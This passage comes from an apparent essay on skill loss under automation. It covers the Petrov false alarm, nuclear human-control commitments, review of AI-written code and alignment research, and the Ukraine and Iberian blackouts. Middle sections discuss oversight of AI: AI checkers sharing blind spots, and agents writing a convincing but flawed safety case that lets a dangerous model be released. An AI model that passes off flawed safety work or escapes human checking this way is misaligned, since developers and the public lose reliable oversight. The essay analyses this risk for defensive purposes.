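Podvig considers it extremely unlikely that the 1983 alarm could have ended in catastrophe, whatever Petrov had reported. Officers at the command posts of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces would have assessed it before the General Staff acted on it. If the General Staff had believed the alarm, the duty officer would have set up a conference call between the political and military leaders. They would probably have done no more than issue a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but did not order a launch. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally from nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

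The Soviet Union could wait because its forces were built to retaliate after an attack. Podvig cites a document based on the assumption that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and expert on Russia's nuclear forces, also played down the importance of Petrov's decision in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). But Dvorkin thought the leaders would have waited for radar confirmation rather than explosions.

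An earlier false alarm supports them. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program to show a visiting official how the system worked, but didn't tell headquarters. The program simulated a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land, and nobody began the procedure for retaliation.

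Podvig acknowledges that almost no documents on these incidents are available and that most of the information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* adds that a warning with more than a certain number of attack indications might have gone straight to the highest levels without confirmation, so a larger false alarm could have skipped some of the checks. Chatham House credits Petrov with calming a situation that could have led to a preliminary command. That is a smaller achievement than preventing a nuclear war, but it would still have mattered in the autumn of 1983.

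Podvig is probably right that Petrov did not save the world single-handedly, but a weaker form of the argument about skill still holds. The practice of waiting for explosions would have protected the world even if every officer had believed the computer, so lost skill could not have weakened it. The other checks relied on people deciding whether to believe a warning. Podvig thinks they would have been sceptical largely because operators understood how unreliable the system was. If officers at every level relied on the same AI assessment and none of them knew its weaknesses, one error could get past all of them (a common cause failure).

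The less time a state is prepared to wait before launching, the more it depends on such people. Since 2020 Russia's published doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch among the grounds for using nuclear weapons, and a 2024 revision added massive launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that the wording is partly meant to keep attackers guessing and that the basic procedure has not changed. A state that did launch on warning alone would give up waiting, the one safeguard that works even when everyone believes a false warning.

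### Commitments on human control in 2025 and 2026

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) records public statements by four of the nine nuclear-armed states on human control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and the United Kingdom have a broader policy, which covers human involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out such decisions. The difference matters in a case like Petrov's, where the error arose in the warning, because a president who personally orders a launch in response to a false warning has still kept the decision under human control.

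In a resolution adopted on December 1, 2025, the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out systems that start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The resolution mentions automation bias, but as something that affects training data and algorithm design. The Assembly did not ask states to make sure that the people in control could judge a warning without the AI.

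The resolution is not legally binding. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. According to RSIS, Russia said it was premature for the General Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear-armed states had done so among themselves. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text left out the possible benefits of AI in these systems. The votes against therefore don't show that these states want machines to make launch decisions, and three of the six nuclear-armed opponents had already endorsed human control in some form.

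Diplomacy made little progress in 2026. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press noted in *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). On December 4, the 75 parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, and warned about AI in early-warning systems as well as in command. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026).

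## People checking AI-written code and research

Petrov had to judge one message from a computer, whereas software engineers and AI researchers increasingly have to judge whole programs and research projects that AI has produced. Their judgement matters most when AI itself could cause a catastrophe, for example if a mistake in training makes a powerful model behave well in tests but dangerously in use. Prevention then means finding the fault before anyone relies on the model.

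Lost skill does little harm to prevention as long as the AI works when people need it. A laboratory that uses AI to screen for dangerous pathogens can reasonably assume it will, because a pathogen does not affect the screening software. But when the hazard is a faulty AI, people cannot rely on that AI to assess its own work. The chance of unavailability, which covers untrustworthy AI as well as missing AI, is then close to 100%, and people have to fall back on their own skill, automatic tests or a different AI.

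*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, could improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Alignment means getting an AI system to behave as its developers intend. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one gave the early version a score of 65% in an audit of ten kinds of bad behaviour, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The audit didn't cover other kinds of bad behaviour, so someone still has to know what else could go wrong.

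### Learning to find errors

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn the skills they need to supervise AI while AI is helping them. They recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who programmed in Python every week but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to use Trio to build two features, with or without an AI assistant that could write correct code on request. They then took a quiz without AI.

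Engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging, or finding an error in code and working out its cause.

Checking code is similar to debugging it. A programmer only has to find one way to make a program work, but a checker has to notice when a program that runs and looks sensible fails in some situation. The checker also has to understand why it fails, or the repair may only hide the fault. Some other programming skills, such as remembering the exact form of a command, matter less if AI writes the code.

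The engineers without AI made more mistakes, including misunderstandings of Trio, and had to resolve them alone. Shen and Tamkin suspect that this is why they learned more about errors. People lose this practice when an assistant spares them the mistakes.

These results concern poor learning rather than the loss of an old skill. The engineers did not know Trio beforehand, and the trial did not measure whether they became worse at the Python they already knew. They also took the quiz within minutes of a single short task, so a low score may be a poor guide to what someone will know after a year in the job. For an employer, the trial is mainly a reason to worry that people who check code in the future will lack the skill to do it.

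Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The 12 engineers who left the coding or the debugging to the AI averaged below 40%. The four of them who relied on it to find and fix errors had the lowest average, 24%, and were also the slowest. Another 12 used the assistant to understand what they were doing, and their groups averaged 65% or more. However, the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so the more capable or curious ones may have asked more questions.

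Other trials have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 participants in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, a modest gain that mostly persisted a week later. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, assistance improved performance at the time but lowered it afterwards by about 0.42 standard deviations. In both cases, people who had the AI produce the answer did worse than people who asked for explanations or hints.

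*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming-contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Most users improved more slowly if their records suggested that AI had replaced practice, but those on the rosters of two leading international contests did not. One explanation is that people have to qualify for these contests without AI, which screens out anyone who has not really learned. So AI need not stop people from becoming good checkers, but an employer who sees only AI-assisted work cannot tell who has become one.

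### More code and less human review

Skilled checkers also need time to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that developers should use AI to double their output within a year. Output meant the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each developer got into the company's code. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written. The average active developer went from 21 changes a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

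The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, and a rough check found no surge of bug fixes after AI-written changes. But the share of changes that at least one other person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Automatic review by AI rose from about 19% of changes to 84%.

The steady revert rate is reassuring about obvious faults, such as frequent crashes, because customers would have complained about them even if nobody had reviewed the code. It is much weaker evidence about subtle faults, because developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem. If the share of faulty changes rose by half while the share of faults that anyone noticed fell by a third, the revert rate would not change. He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they say they cannot rule out harm to quality,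 since their measures miss many defects and maintenance problems.

The figures don't show that checking got worse, either. AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or people may never have caught very much. The study also didn't measure anyone's skill. The number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so having too little time to review all the code is enough to explain the thinner review. Reviewers did not trust AI-written code more than other code. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and they drew slightly more comments.

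Cursory review could weaken developers' skills, because they get to know a company's code partly by reviewing it. A reviewer who approves one change after another without comment is also prone to automation bias.

Something similar is happening in code that AI developers share publicly, where faults could end up in future AI systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Where there was no trace of AI use, another person formally reviewed about 80% of changes throughout the period. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Among the contributors who automated most heavily, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their rate was already low before they had AI agents to write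 code, so AI can explain only part of it.

### Research that is hard to score

Where success is easy to measure, automatic tests can make up for a lot of missing human skill. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 agents devised training methods to correct ten failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Benchmarks, or standard tests, scored every attempt. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, also had up to eight hours each to devise a method. The researchers tackled seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a researcher's idea to start from did not help them.

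The contest was uneven, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing how they scored, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored attempts. But the agents' methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and nearly always reduced bad behaviour in longer conversations designed to provoke it. This makes it unlikely that the agents had only found ways to do well on the original tests.

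AI does much worse when only expert opinion can settle the matter. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. On the 92 pairs of proposals in the final test, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time.

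Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, a model's score can be off by about ten percentage points, so the test is weak evidence of which model has the best judgement.

Human judgement of research is not very reliable either. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. The 77% applies to pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale and was strongly confident about, so it would be lower for closer calls. Baig and colleagues also allowed only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. More fundamentally, the test measures agreement with a small group of researchers, so a model with better judgement than theirs could fail it. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which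 would succeed.

Some of the models' weaknesses look fixable. Their preferences shifted with the order of the two proposals, and they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

Judgement was also the weak point in a more realistic trial. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave AI agents the questions from two of their own unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars to spend. They produced two papers, and the researchers rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor data. Two papers are a small sample, however, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them.

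These findings suggest that human judgement still matters where results are hard to measure, and matters less each time somebody finds a good measure. The forum writer frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, hopes that handing the scored tasks to AI would free researchers for the rest, but notes that people would still have to decide which scores are worth improving. It is unclear where future researchers would learn to do that, because such judgement probably comes in part from years of running experiments, and AI takes over the experiments with clear scores first.

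### Whether other AIs can do the checking

Other AIs could arguably do the checking instead of people. AI reviewers already cover most changes at the company that He and colleagues studied, and lack of time doesn't limit them. They can be useful even on open-ended research. In the trial with the two unpublished papers, AI reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, though the agents responded by adding caveats instead of fixing the problems.

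How much a second checker adds depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of faults get past both. If they have exactly the same blind spots, 10% still get past, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Real pairs will fall somewhere in between. But if every current model misses the same 5% of faults, adding more of these models as reviewers can't reduce the share that gets through below 5%. Someone who assumed independence would expect three reviewers to let through only 0.1% of faults, when the true figure was at least 5%.

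An AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI whose work it checks. Models learn from much the same text, and developers often use one model for both jobs, as Chen and colleagues did. Of the methods their agents proposed against sycophancy, 98% used the same basic technique, and 95% of those against power-seeking shared another. This similarity is unsurprising, since the agents were copies of one model and could read one another's results. Models from eight developers did poorly on TASTE, but they may have made different mistakes. None of these results measures how often models miss the same faults.

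*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains how shared blind spots could affect AI safety research. AI agents might produce a convincing case that a new model is safe, with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The developers would then release a dangerous model believing it was safe. This could happen without any AI trying to deceive anyone.

People share blind spots too, especially if they trained in the same field and read the same papers. But they learn differently from AI models, so their mistakes are more likely to differ from the models'. A person who finds far fewer faults than an AI reviewer can therefore still be useful if some of those faults are ones that all the AI reviewers miss. Someone who has learned to check code mainly by asking an AI what is wrong with it is less likely to find such faults.

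People can test whether two AIs have the same blind spots by giving both the same work with known faults and counting how often they miss the same ones. Someone has to supply the faults and be sure of the right answers. That is feasible for code but much harder for research proposals, on which even confident experts often disagree. AI checkers could greatly reduce the number of skilled people needed for prevention, but those who remain would have to be good enough to judge the checkers.

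## Two blackouts: Ukraine in 2015, Spain and Portugal in 2025

People who check AI-written code can usually take longer if they need to. Grid operators sometimes have only seconds, and at other times have hours but no working computers. In western Ukraine in December 2015, attackers cut off the electricity and disabled the remote controls, so crews had to restore the supply by hand. In Spain and Portugal in April 2025, the grid collapsed before its operators could intervene, and restarting it took until the next morning. Neither blackout happened because people had lost skills to AI. But both grids relied heavily on automation and remote control, so the blackouts show what people can and cannot do when those systems fail.

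Electricity travels from power stations along high-voltage transmission lines, then along lower-voltage distribution lines to homes and businesses. The lines meet at substations, where large switches called circuit breakers connect and disconnect them. Most substations have no permanent staff. Operators in a distant control room watch readings on a screen and open or close breakers with a mouse, using a type of control system called SCADA. Restarting a grid after a total shutdown is difficult because most power stations need electricity for their pumps and controls before they can generate any. They can get it from a neighbouring grid that is still running. Otherwise the operators need a black start, in which a few specially equipped stations start up from their own batteries, diesel engines or stored water. Each station supplies a small separate area, called an island. Operators then add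 generators and customers a few at a time, keeping supply and demand in balance, until they can join the islands.

If we treat a blackout as the catastrophe, prevention means keeping the grid running, and response means limiting how far the blackout spreads and how long it lasts. Neither blackout was long enough to test resilience, as a lasting worldwide loss of electricity would.

### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

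The attackers emailed infected documents to employees of three regional distribution companies, stole passwords and moved from office computers into the control systems. They appear to have got in more than six months before the blackout, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a report by the North American electricity industry's security centre (E-ISAC) and SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. The US government attributes the attack to Russian state hackers in an update to CISA's alert *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*.

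At about 3:30 p.m. on December 23, operators saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open breakers. The attackers opened breakers at more than 50 substations and cut power to about 225,000 customers, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). A customer is a household or a business, so more people than that lost power.

The attackers also sabotaged the recovery. They changed passwords to lock the operators out and wiped workstations and servers. They overwrote the software in the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even from a working computer. They cut the backup power to a control centre and flooded one company's phone lines with calls (Sobczak and Behr, 2016, *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*).

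A single intrusion had therefore both caused the emergency and removed the normal means of ending it. Menon feared that a sudden loss of AI could do much the same to hospitals.

The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. One of them, Kyivoblenergo, had reconnected all its customers by 6:56 p.m., about three and a half hours after the attack began. All three had restored service within six hours, according to SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*.

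Losing a control system doesn't usually cut off power. Michael Assante of SANS had seen many utilities lose theirs without an outage, because breakers stay as they are until something moves them. Dependence on remote control did serious harm in Ukraine only because attackers had also opened the breakers. Deskilling would also do little harm until breakers opened, so a utility whose crews had forgotten how to work by hand might notice nothing wrong even when its control system was down.

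The recovery was less complete than the six-hour figure suggests. Two months later, engineers were still operating the substations by hand, and *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* reports that the companies lost their automation for almost a year. Lee and Conway, who wrote that paper and helped to write the E-ISAC analysis, think people often mistake the quick restoration for a defensive success. Part of the difficulty was that nobody could be sure the attackers had gone, so although the computers might have run, the companies did not trust their networks enough to return to normal operation. People had to keep doing the machines' work for months, which is much more demanding than one evening of emergency repairs.

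Circumstances also made the first evening easier. The attackers had cut off local distribution networks, but the national transmission grid kept running, so electricity was available on the other side of each open breaker and crews did not need a black start. The weather was mild for December, and Sobczak and Behr note that the affected areas were used to power cuts and that critical services such as hospitals kept backup generators. E-ISAC rates the overall effect on the power system as low, since the blackout was short and affected a very small share of Ukraine's consumers. The case is good evidence that people can do a simple task by hand across dozens of sites, but it doesn't show that they could restart a dead national grid.

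### Manual controls and the people to work them

SANS praised the Ukrainian crews but warned that utilities more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems in this way. Robert Lee, who founded the industrial security company Dragos, made a similar point in SecurityWeek's *Role of Malware in Ukrainian Power Outages Analyzed*. He expected an attack on an American or western European grid to do less damage, but thought that any resulting outage could be harder to end. Experts made these judgements in the weeks after the attack, without testing them. A review of nine American utilities, published the same month, found that all of them had detailed plans for recovering from a widespread blackout. The reviewers still devoted 102 pages to ways to strengthen the plans, partly to establish whether they would work in practice.

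The warning about automation combines two problems. The first is whether the equipment can be operated by hand. Ukrainian substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era, as E&E News reported in 2016. If a breaker responds only to commands from a computer, even the most experienced engineer may be unable to close it by hand. The second is whether staff know what to do. Suzanne Spaulding, then a senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, credited the crews who drove out, knew where to go and found the breakers that the attackers had opened. Lee and Conway also say that the operators "still knew how to run things manually".

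Deskilling concerns only the second problem. A utility that removed its manual controls would be in trouble even if its staff had lost no skill, so a slow recovery at a highly automated utility would not by itself show that deskilling was to blame. Lost skill is also harder to detect than missing controls, because an inspector can see whether a substation has a manual control but cannot tell by looking at it whether anyone on the night shift has ever used it.

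The number of people matters too. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 substations lose power and a crew needs an hour for each, including the drive. Twenty-five crews could finish in two hours, while five equally skilled crews would need ten. Remote control saves money partly because a utility needs fewer people near its substations. E&E News quotes a recollection of a worker called Fred who, a generation earlier, used to sleep at the substation and change a setting when told to. Marty Edwards, who directed the US government's industrial cybersecurity team, pointed out that manual control is easier to maintain in one small region than across several states.

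The Ukrainian crews' skill seems to have come from ordinary work. According to Lee and Conway, they already knew what to do when lightning or a breakdown put equipment out of action. Many Ukrainians had also lived with electricity rationing for much of the decade after independence, so the companies probably had plenty of practice switching supplies off and on. If so, better prevention can weaken response, because crews on a more reliable grid get less practice, even if nobody replaces them with machines.

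Cris Thomas, a cybersecurity strategist, disagreed that American utilities should go back to manual methods. He called it a step backward to pursue manual operation at the expense of better digital defences. He had a point, since a utility that keeps attackers out does not need to recover from them. E-ISAC also found weaknesses that better digital security could have fixed. Remote logins apparently required only a password, and there was no sign that anyone was continuously monitoring the control network for intruders. But Scott Aaronson, who handled security for a group representing large American utilities, replied in effect that no protection works every time, so utilities need some way to keep the power on when their defences fail.

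Automation had also helped make the attack possible. E-ISAC notes that the three companies were attractive targets because their systems could open breakers remotely at many substations. An attacker could not have blacked out a fully manual network with a few stolen passwords. Automation therefore weakened prevention here by exposing the network to attack, not through lost skill.

### A collapse in less than 90 seconds

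The Iberian blackout began with a rise in voltage. Grid equipment works safely only within a certain range of voltages, and power stations disconnect themselves if the voltage gets too high. Operators control voltage partly through reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Operators can lower the voltage by connecting a shunt reactor, a large coil that absorbs reactive power.

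ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 members from grid operators and regulators across Europe to investigate the 2025 blackout. The panel published its final report in March 2026 and found no single cause. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes the findings in detail.

In the half hour before the collapse on April 28, 2025, power swung back and forth across the grid in two episodes of a few minutes each. Spanish and French operators stopped the swings by reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting some lines, but this raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines tend to push voltage up. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which lower voltage, when the voltage was low during the swings. At 12:32 p.m., only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E's presentation *Expert Panel Final Report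 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

The voltage then began to climb. Large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules at the time required them to absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, so they absorbed less when absorbing more would have helped limit the rise. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected and took 355 megawatts of generation with it. Nineteen seconds later, 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz, and another 928 megawatts in several regions followed within two seconds. Each loss removed equipment that had been holding the voltage down, which pushed it higher and caused further disconnections.

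At 12:33:19 the Spanish and Portuguese grids began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and five seconds later the last link to France disconnected. The collapse took 84 seconds from the start of the voltage rise and 27 seconds from the first large disconnection. More than two fifths of the reactors' capacity was still unused, because operators had to decide which reactors to connect and then switch them by hand. The panel recommended automatic control. Its simulations indicated that the cascade could have been avoided if the grid had been able to absorb more reactive power.

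Even very skilled operators would have struggled to act in time. ENTSO-E's earlier presentation, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), gives the voltage on the transmission side as 417.9 kilovolts when the transformer near Granada disconnected. This was below the usual European limit of 420 kilovolts and well below the 435 that Spain allowed, so an operator watching that reading would have seen nothing out of bounds. pv magazine reported that operators also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the system required and what generators were supplying. To stop the cascade in the last minute, someone would have had to recognise the danger from incomplete information and then connect several reactors almost at once.

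Skill could have made more difference earlier in the day. A generating unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before, and another replaced it overnight. In the morning, the Spanish grid operator assessed the system's security and decided it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. This decision is not among the causes in the panel's simplified diagram, so it may not have mattered. But this was preventive work for which people had hours rather than seconds, and good judgement could have left the grid with a larger safety margin.

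More automation would not necessarily have helped, since automatic equipment did much of the damage. Some power plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some did so instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. Emergency systems in Spain and Portugal automatically cut off customers to save the rest of the grid. They worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, not a rapid rise in voltage.

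Automatic equipment can act in time, but only people who understand the grid can work out beforehand what it should do. They have to choose the settings, check that power plants use them, and anticipate new kinds of failure. If engineers came to rely on AI for this and could no longer judge its work, blackouts would be harder to prevent, even though human skill was of little use in the last 90 seconds before the blackout.

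### Restarting Spain and Portugal

Both countries used a mixture of black starts and help from neighbours. Spain began with electricity from France and Morocco, while some of its own power stations attempted black starts. Portugal, whose only land neighbour was also without power, had to begin with two black-start stations. Both stations failed to start at first. According to an early account of the restoration (ENTSO-E, 2025), one started at 4:11 p.m., more than three and a half hours after the collapse, and the other at 5:26 p.m. A line from Spain was live again at 6:36 p.m., which sped up the work.

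Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 12:22 a.m., just under 12 hours after the blackout began, and Spain's at about 4 a.m., after nearly 16 hours. Some customers waited longer, because local networks can stay down after the transmission grid is back. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that it had restored 99.95% of demand by 7 a.m.

Black starts failed in several parts of Spain, including Galicia, Cantabria and Andalusia, and operators had to bring in electricity from neighbouring areas. These failures delayed the recovery but were not disastrous, because France and Morocco still had power. If the blackout had covered most of Europe, the same failures could have left whole regions without power until operators elsewhere completed a black start. The Iberian restoration was therefore an easier test than recovering from a continental blackout would be, although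 it was much harder than closing breakers in Ukraine.

The panel also found that voice communications had failed at distribution companies and power stations, though not at the two national grid operators. Each step of a black start requires people in different places to act together, so skilled staff who cannot reach one another may do little better than unskilled ones. For example, an operator who connects too many customers at once can overload an island and shut it down again.

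Skill in restoring a grid can also go out of date even if nobody forgets anything. Operators could not see or control many small solar installations, whose output made some of the islands unstable. An engineer who had learned to restart a grid 20 years earlier, when nearly all generation came from large power stations, would have known little about this problem.

It is unclear how much of the delay was due to a lack of skill. Power Magazine's account mentions stations that were hard to start, unstable islands and failed communications, but doesn't attribute any of these to staff who had lost the ability to do their jobs. A station may fail to start because of poor maintenance, an unpractised crew or both. Still, the panel clearly thought that practice would help. It recommended that:

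- realistic tests of black starts, and of running isolated islands, should be mandatory every three years;
- grid operators, distribution companies and major grid users should train together for restoration at least every three years, including how to add customers and rejoin islands;
- grid operators and key power stations should have at least 24 hours of voice communication and data links that work in a blackout and don't depend on public telephone networks.

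Digital Substation adds that a station should repeat its black-start test after significant changes to its voltage regulation or protection systems. That would catch some faults that new equipment introduces between regular tests.

These recommendations address both equipment and people. A black-start test shows whether a station can start and gives its crew some practice, while joint training deals with misunderstandings between organisations. But three years is a long gap between exercises for a complicated task. Someone could work in a control room for almost three years without taking part in one, and would complete only about ten in a 30-year career. Twenty-four hours of backup communications would have covered the Iberian restoration, but with only about eight hours to spare on the Spanish transmission grid. The panel described its recommendations as voluntary, so regulators and companies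 must decide whether to act on them.

### When speed rules out human skill

People can only use a skill if they have time for it. Petrov had several minutes, which was enough to compare the computer's warning with other evidence. The Spanish operators had a minute and a half at most, so losing the skill of switching shunt reactors by hand would have made almost no difference. Automatic reactors should make such a collapse less likely, and losing manual practice seems a minor loss in comparison. This fits the first half of the claim, that prevention can hold up well when people lose skill, as long as enough people can still design and check the automation.

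Machines also carried out the first part of the response. When the Iberian grid fell out of step, automatic protection cut it off from its neighbours, and apart from a small area of southern France the rest of Europe had no serious disturbance. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* lists this separation among the things that worked well. Deskilling could hardly have weakened it, since nobody could have done it by hand in the few seconds available. Restoring the supply, the slower part of the response, took hours and required judgement, coordination and people on site. On a power grid, lost skill would do most of its harm during restoration.

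Attackers are also getting faster. For a second attack on Ukraine's grid in December 2016, they used CRASHOVERRIDE, malicious software designed to attack transmission substations. Lee and Conway say that work that took 20 people 45 minutes in 2015 took 45 seconds in this attack. An operator has little chance of interrupting an attack that fast, but a crew can still drive out afterwards and close the breakers, if the equipment allows it and the crew knows how. Manual skill therefore remains as useful for recovery, even as faster attacks make it less useful for prevention.

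AI might eventually help with recovery too, for example by guiding an inexperienced crew through a black start. It would need its own electricity and a working connection to the crew, both of which can fail in a blackout. In Ukraine, the attackers disabled tools that would have made restoration easier, and future attackers might do the same to an AI assistant.

Neither blackout shows how much harm deskilling would do, because neither offers a comparison of crews who had kept their skills with similar crews who had lost them. Ukraine shows that retained skill helps under fairly easy conditions. The Iberian restoration shows that even a modern grid can be hard to restart when neighbouring grids still have power.

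Automation that makes blackouts rarer could still make long ones more common. Suppose, with invented figures, that it cuts the yearly chance of a national blackout from 2% to 1%, but crews lose practice and the chance that a blackout lasts more than a week rises from 1% to 3%. The yearly chance of a blackout that long would then rise from 0.02% to 0.03%. Automatic shunt reactors alone would probably not have this effect, since operators don't learn how to do a black start by connecting reactors. Automating the work that field crews do after ordinary faults would be more likely to, because it would take away the experience that the Ukrainian crews relied on.

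## What happened when AI or automation was suddenly withdrawn

In the blackouts, people lost electricity or communications as well as automation, so it is hard to tell how much of their trouble came from relying on the automation. Sometimes people lose only the tool, because their employer drops it, a government blocks it or it breaks down, and they still have power, the internet and their colleagues. These withdrawals test people much less severely than a blackout does, but they make it easier to see the effects of depending on the tool.

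Someone who loses a tool may work more slowly, no longer be able to do the task, or switch to another tool. Only the inability to do the task is deskilling. Even people whose skills are intact can be expected to slow down when they lose a useful tool. If they quickly switch to another one, we learn little about their skill because they never have to work unaided.

### Accountants who lost their software

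The clearest example of lost skill involves an ordinary accounting program without AI. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied a Finnish IT services company with almost 1,000 employees that dropped the program in 2015 after using it for more than a decade.

The program handled fixed assets, things a company keeps for years, such as machinery. Accountants spread the cost of a fixed asset over several years, and Finnish rules let a company write off part of the cost in its own accounts before it does so for tax. If it writes off €20,000 in its accounts but only €10,000 for tax, someone has to track the difference, possibly for years. The program calculated both figures and filled in the tax forms. The general accounting system that replaced it left accountants to do most of this work in spreadsheets.

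Several times the accountants did not know how to calculate or report a write-off. After the change, nobody allocated the differences between the two sets of figures to the fixed assets, which the old program had done automatically. The people who chose the new system had apparently left the function out as a "luxury feature". The accountants discovered the missed step when the balance sheet did not add up. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues say this took two years, but an accountant they quote remembered noticing after one.

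Nobody had noticed the loss of skill earlier because the program worked so well. Its supplier answered questions and kept it up to date, and neither the tax office nor the auditors complained about its reports. The program printed explanations of unusual entries that tax officials were likely to ask about. It also had help pages describing its logic, but the accountants rarely read them. They got little out of training on changes in tax law, since they knew an update would cover them. When the company was preparing to switch systems, the accountants could not say which features they needed, because they didn't know everything the old program did.

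A missing skill of this kind is particularly dangerous because people who don't know that a task exists have no reason to look up how to do it, as they could if they had only forgotten. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues argue in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023) that managers can become complacent along with their staff, so that neither group realises that skills are eroding.

The accountants recovered in several ways. They studied the regulations and copied the old program's tax form into a spreadsheet. They could still open the program to view past records, so they checked their new calculations against its old ones. They solved problems together and wrote manuals for themselves and new colleagues. The company sent them on courses run by the chamber of commerce and paid the old program's supplier for advice on the hardest cases. One accountant, who had previously done mostly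 basic accounting, now spent most of her time on fixed assets. Losing the program would therefore have slowed the work even if nobody had lost any skill.

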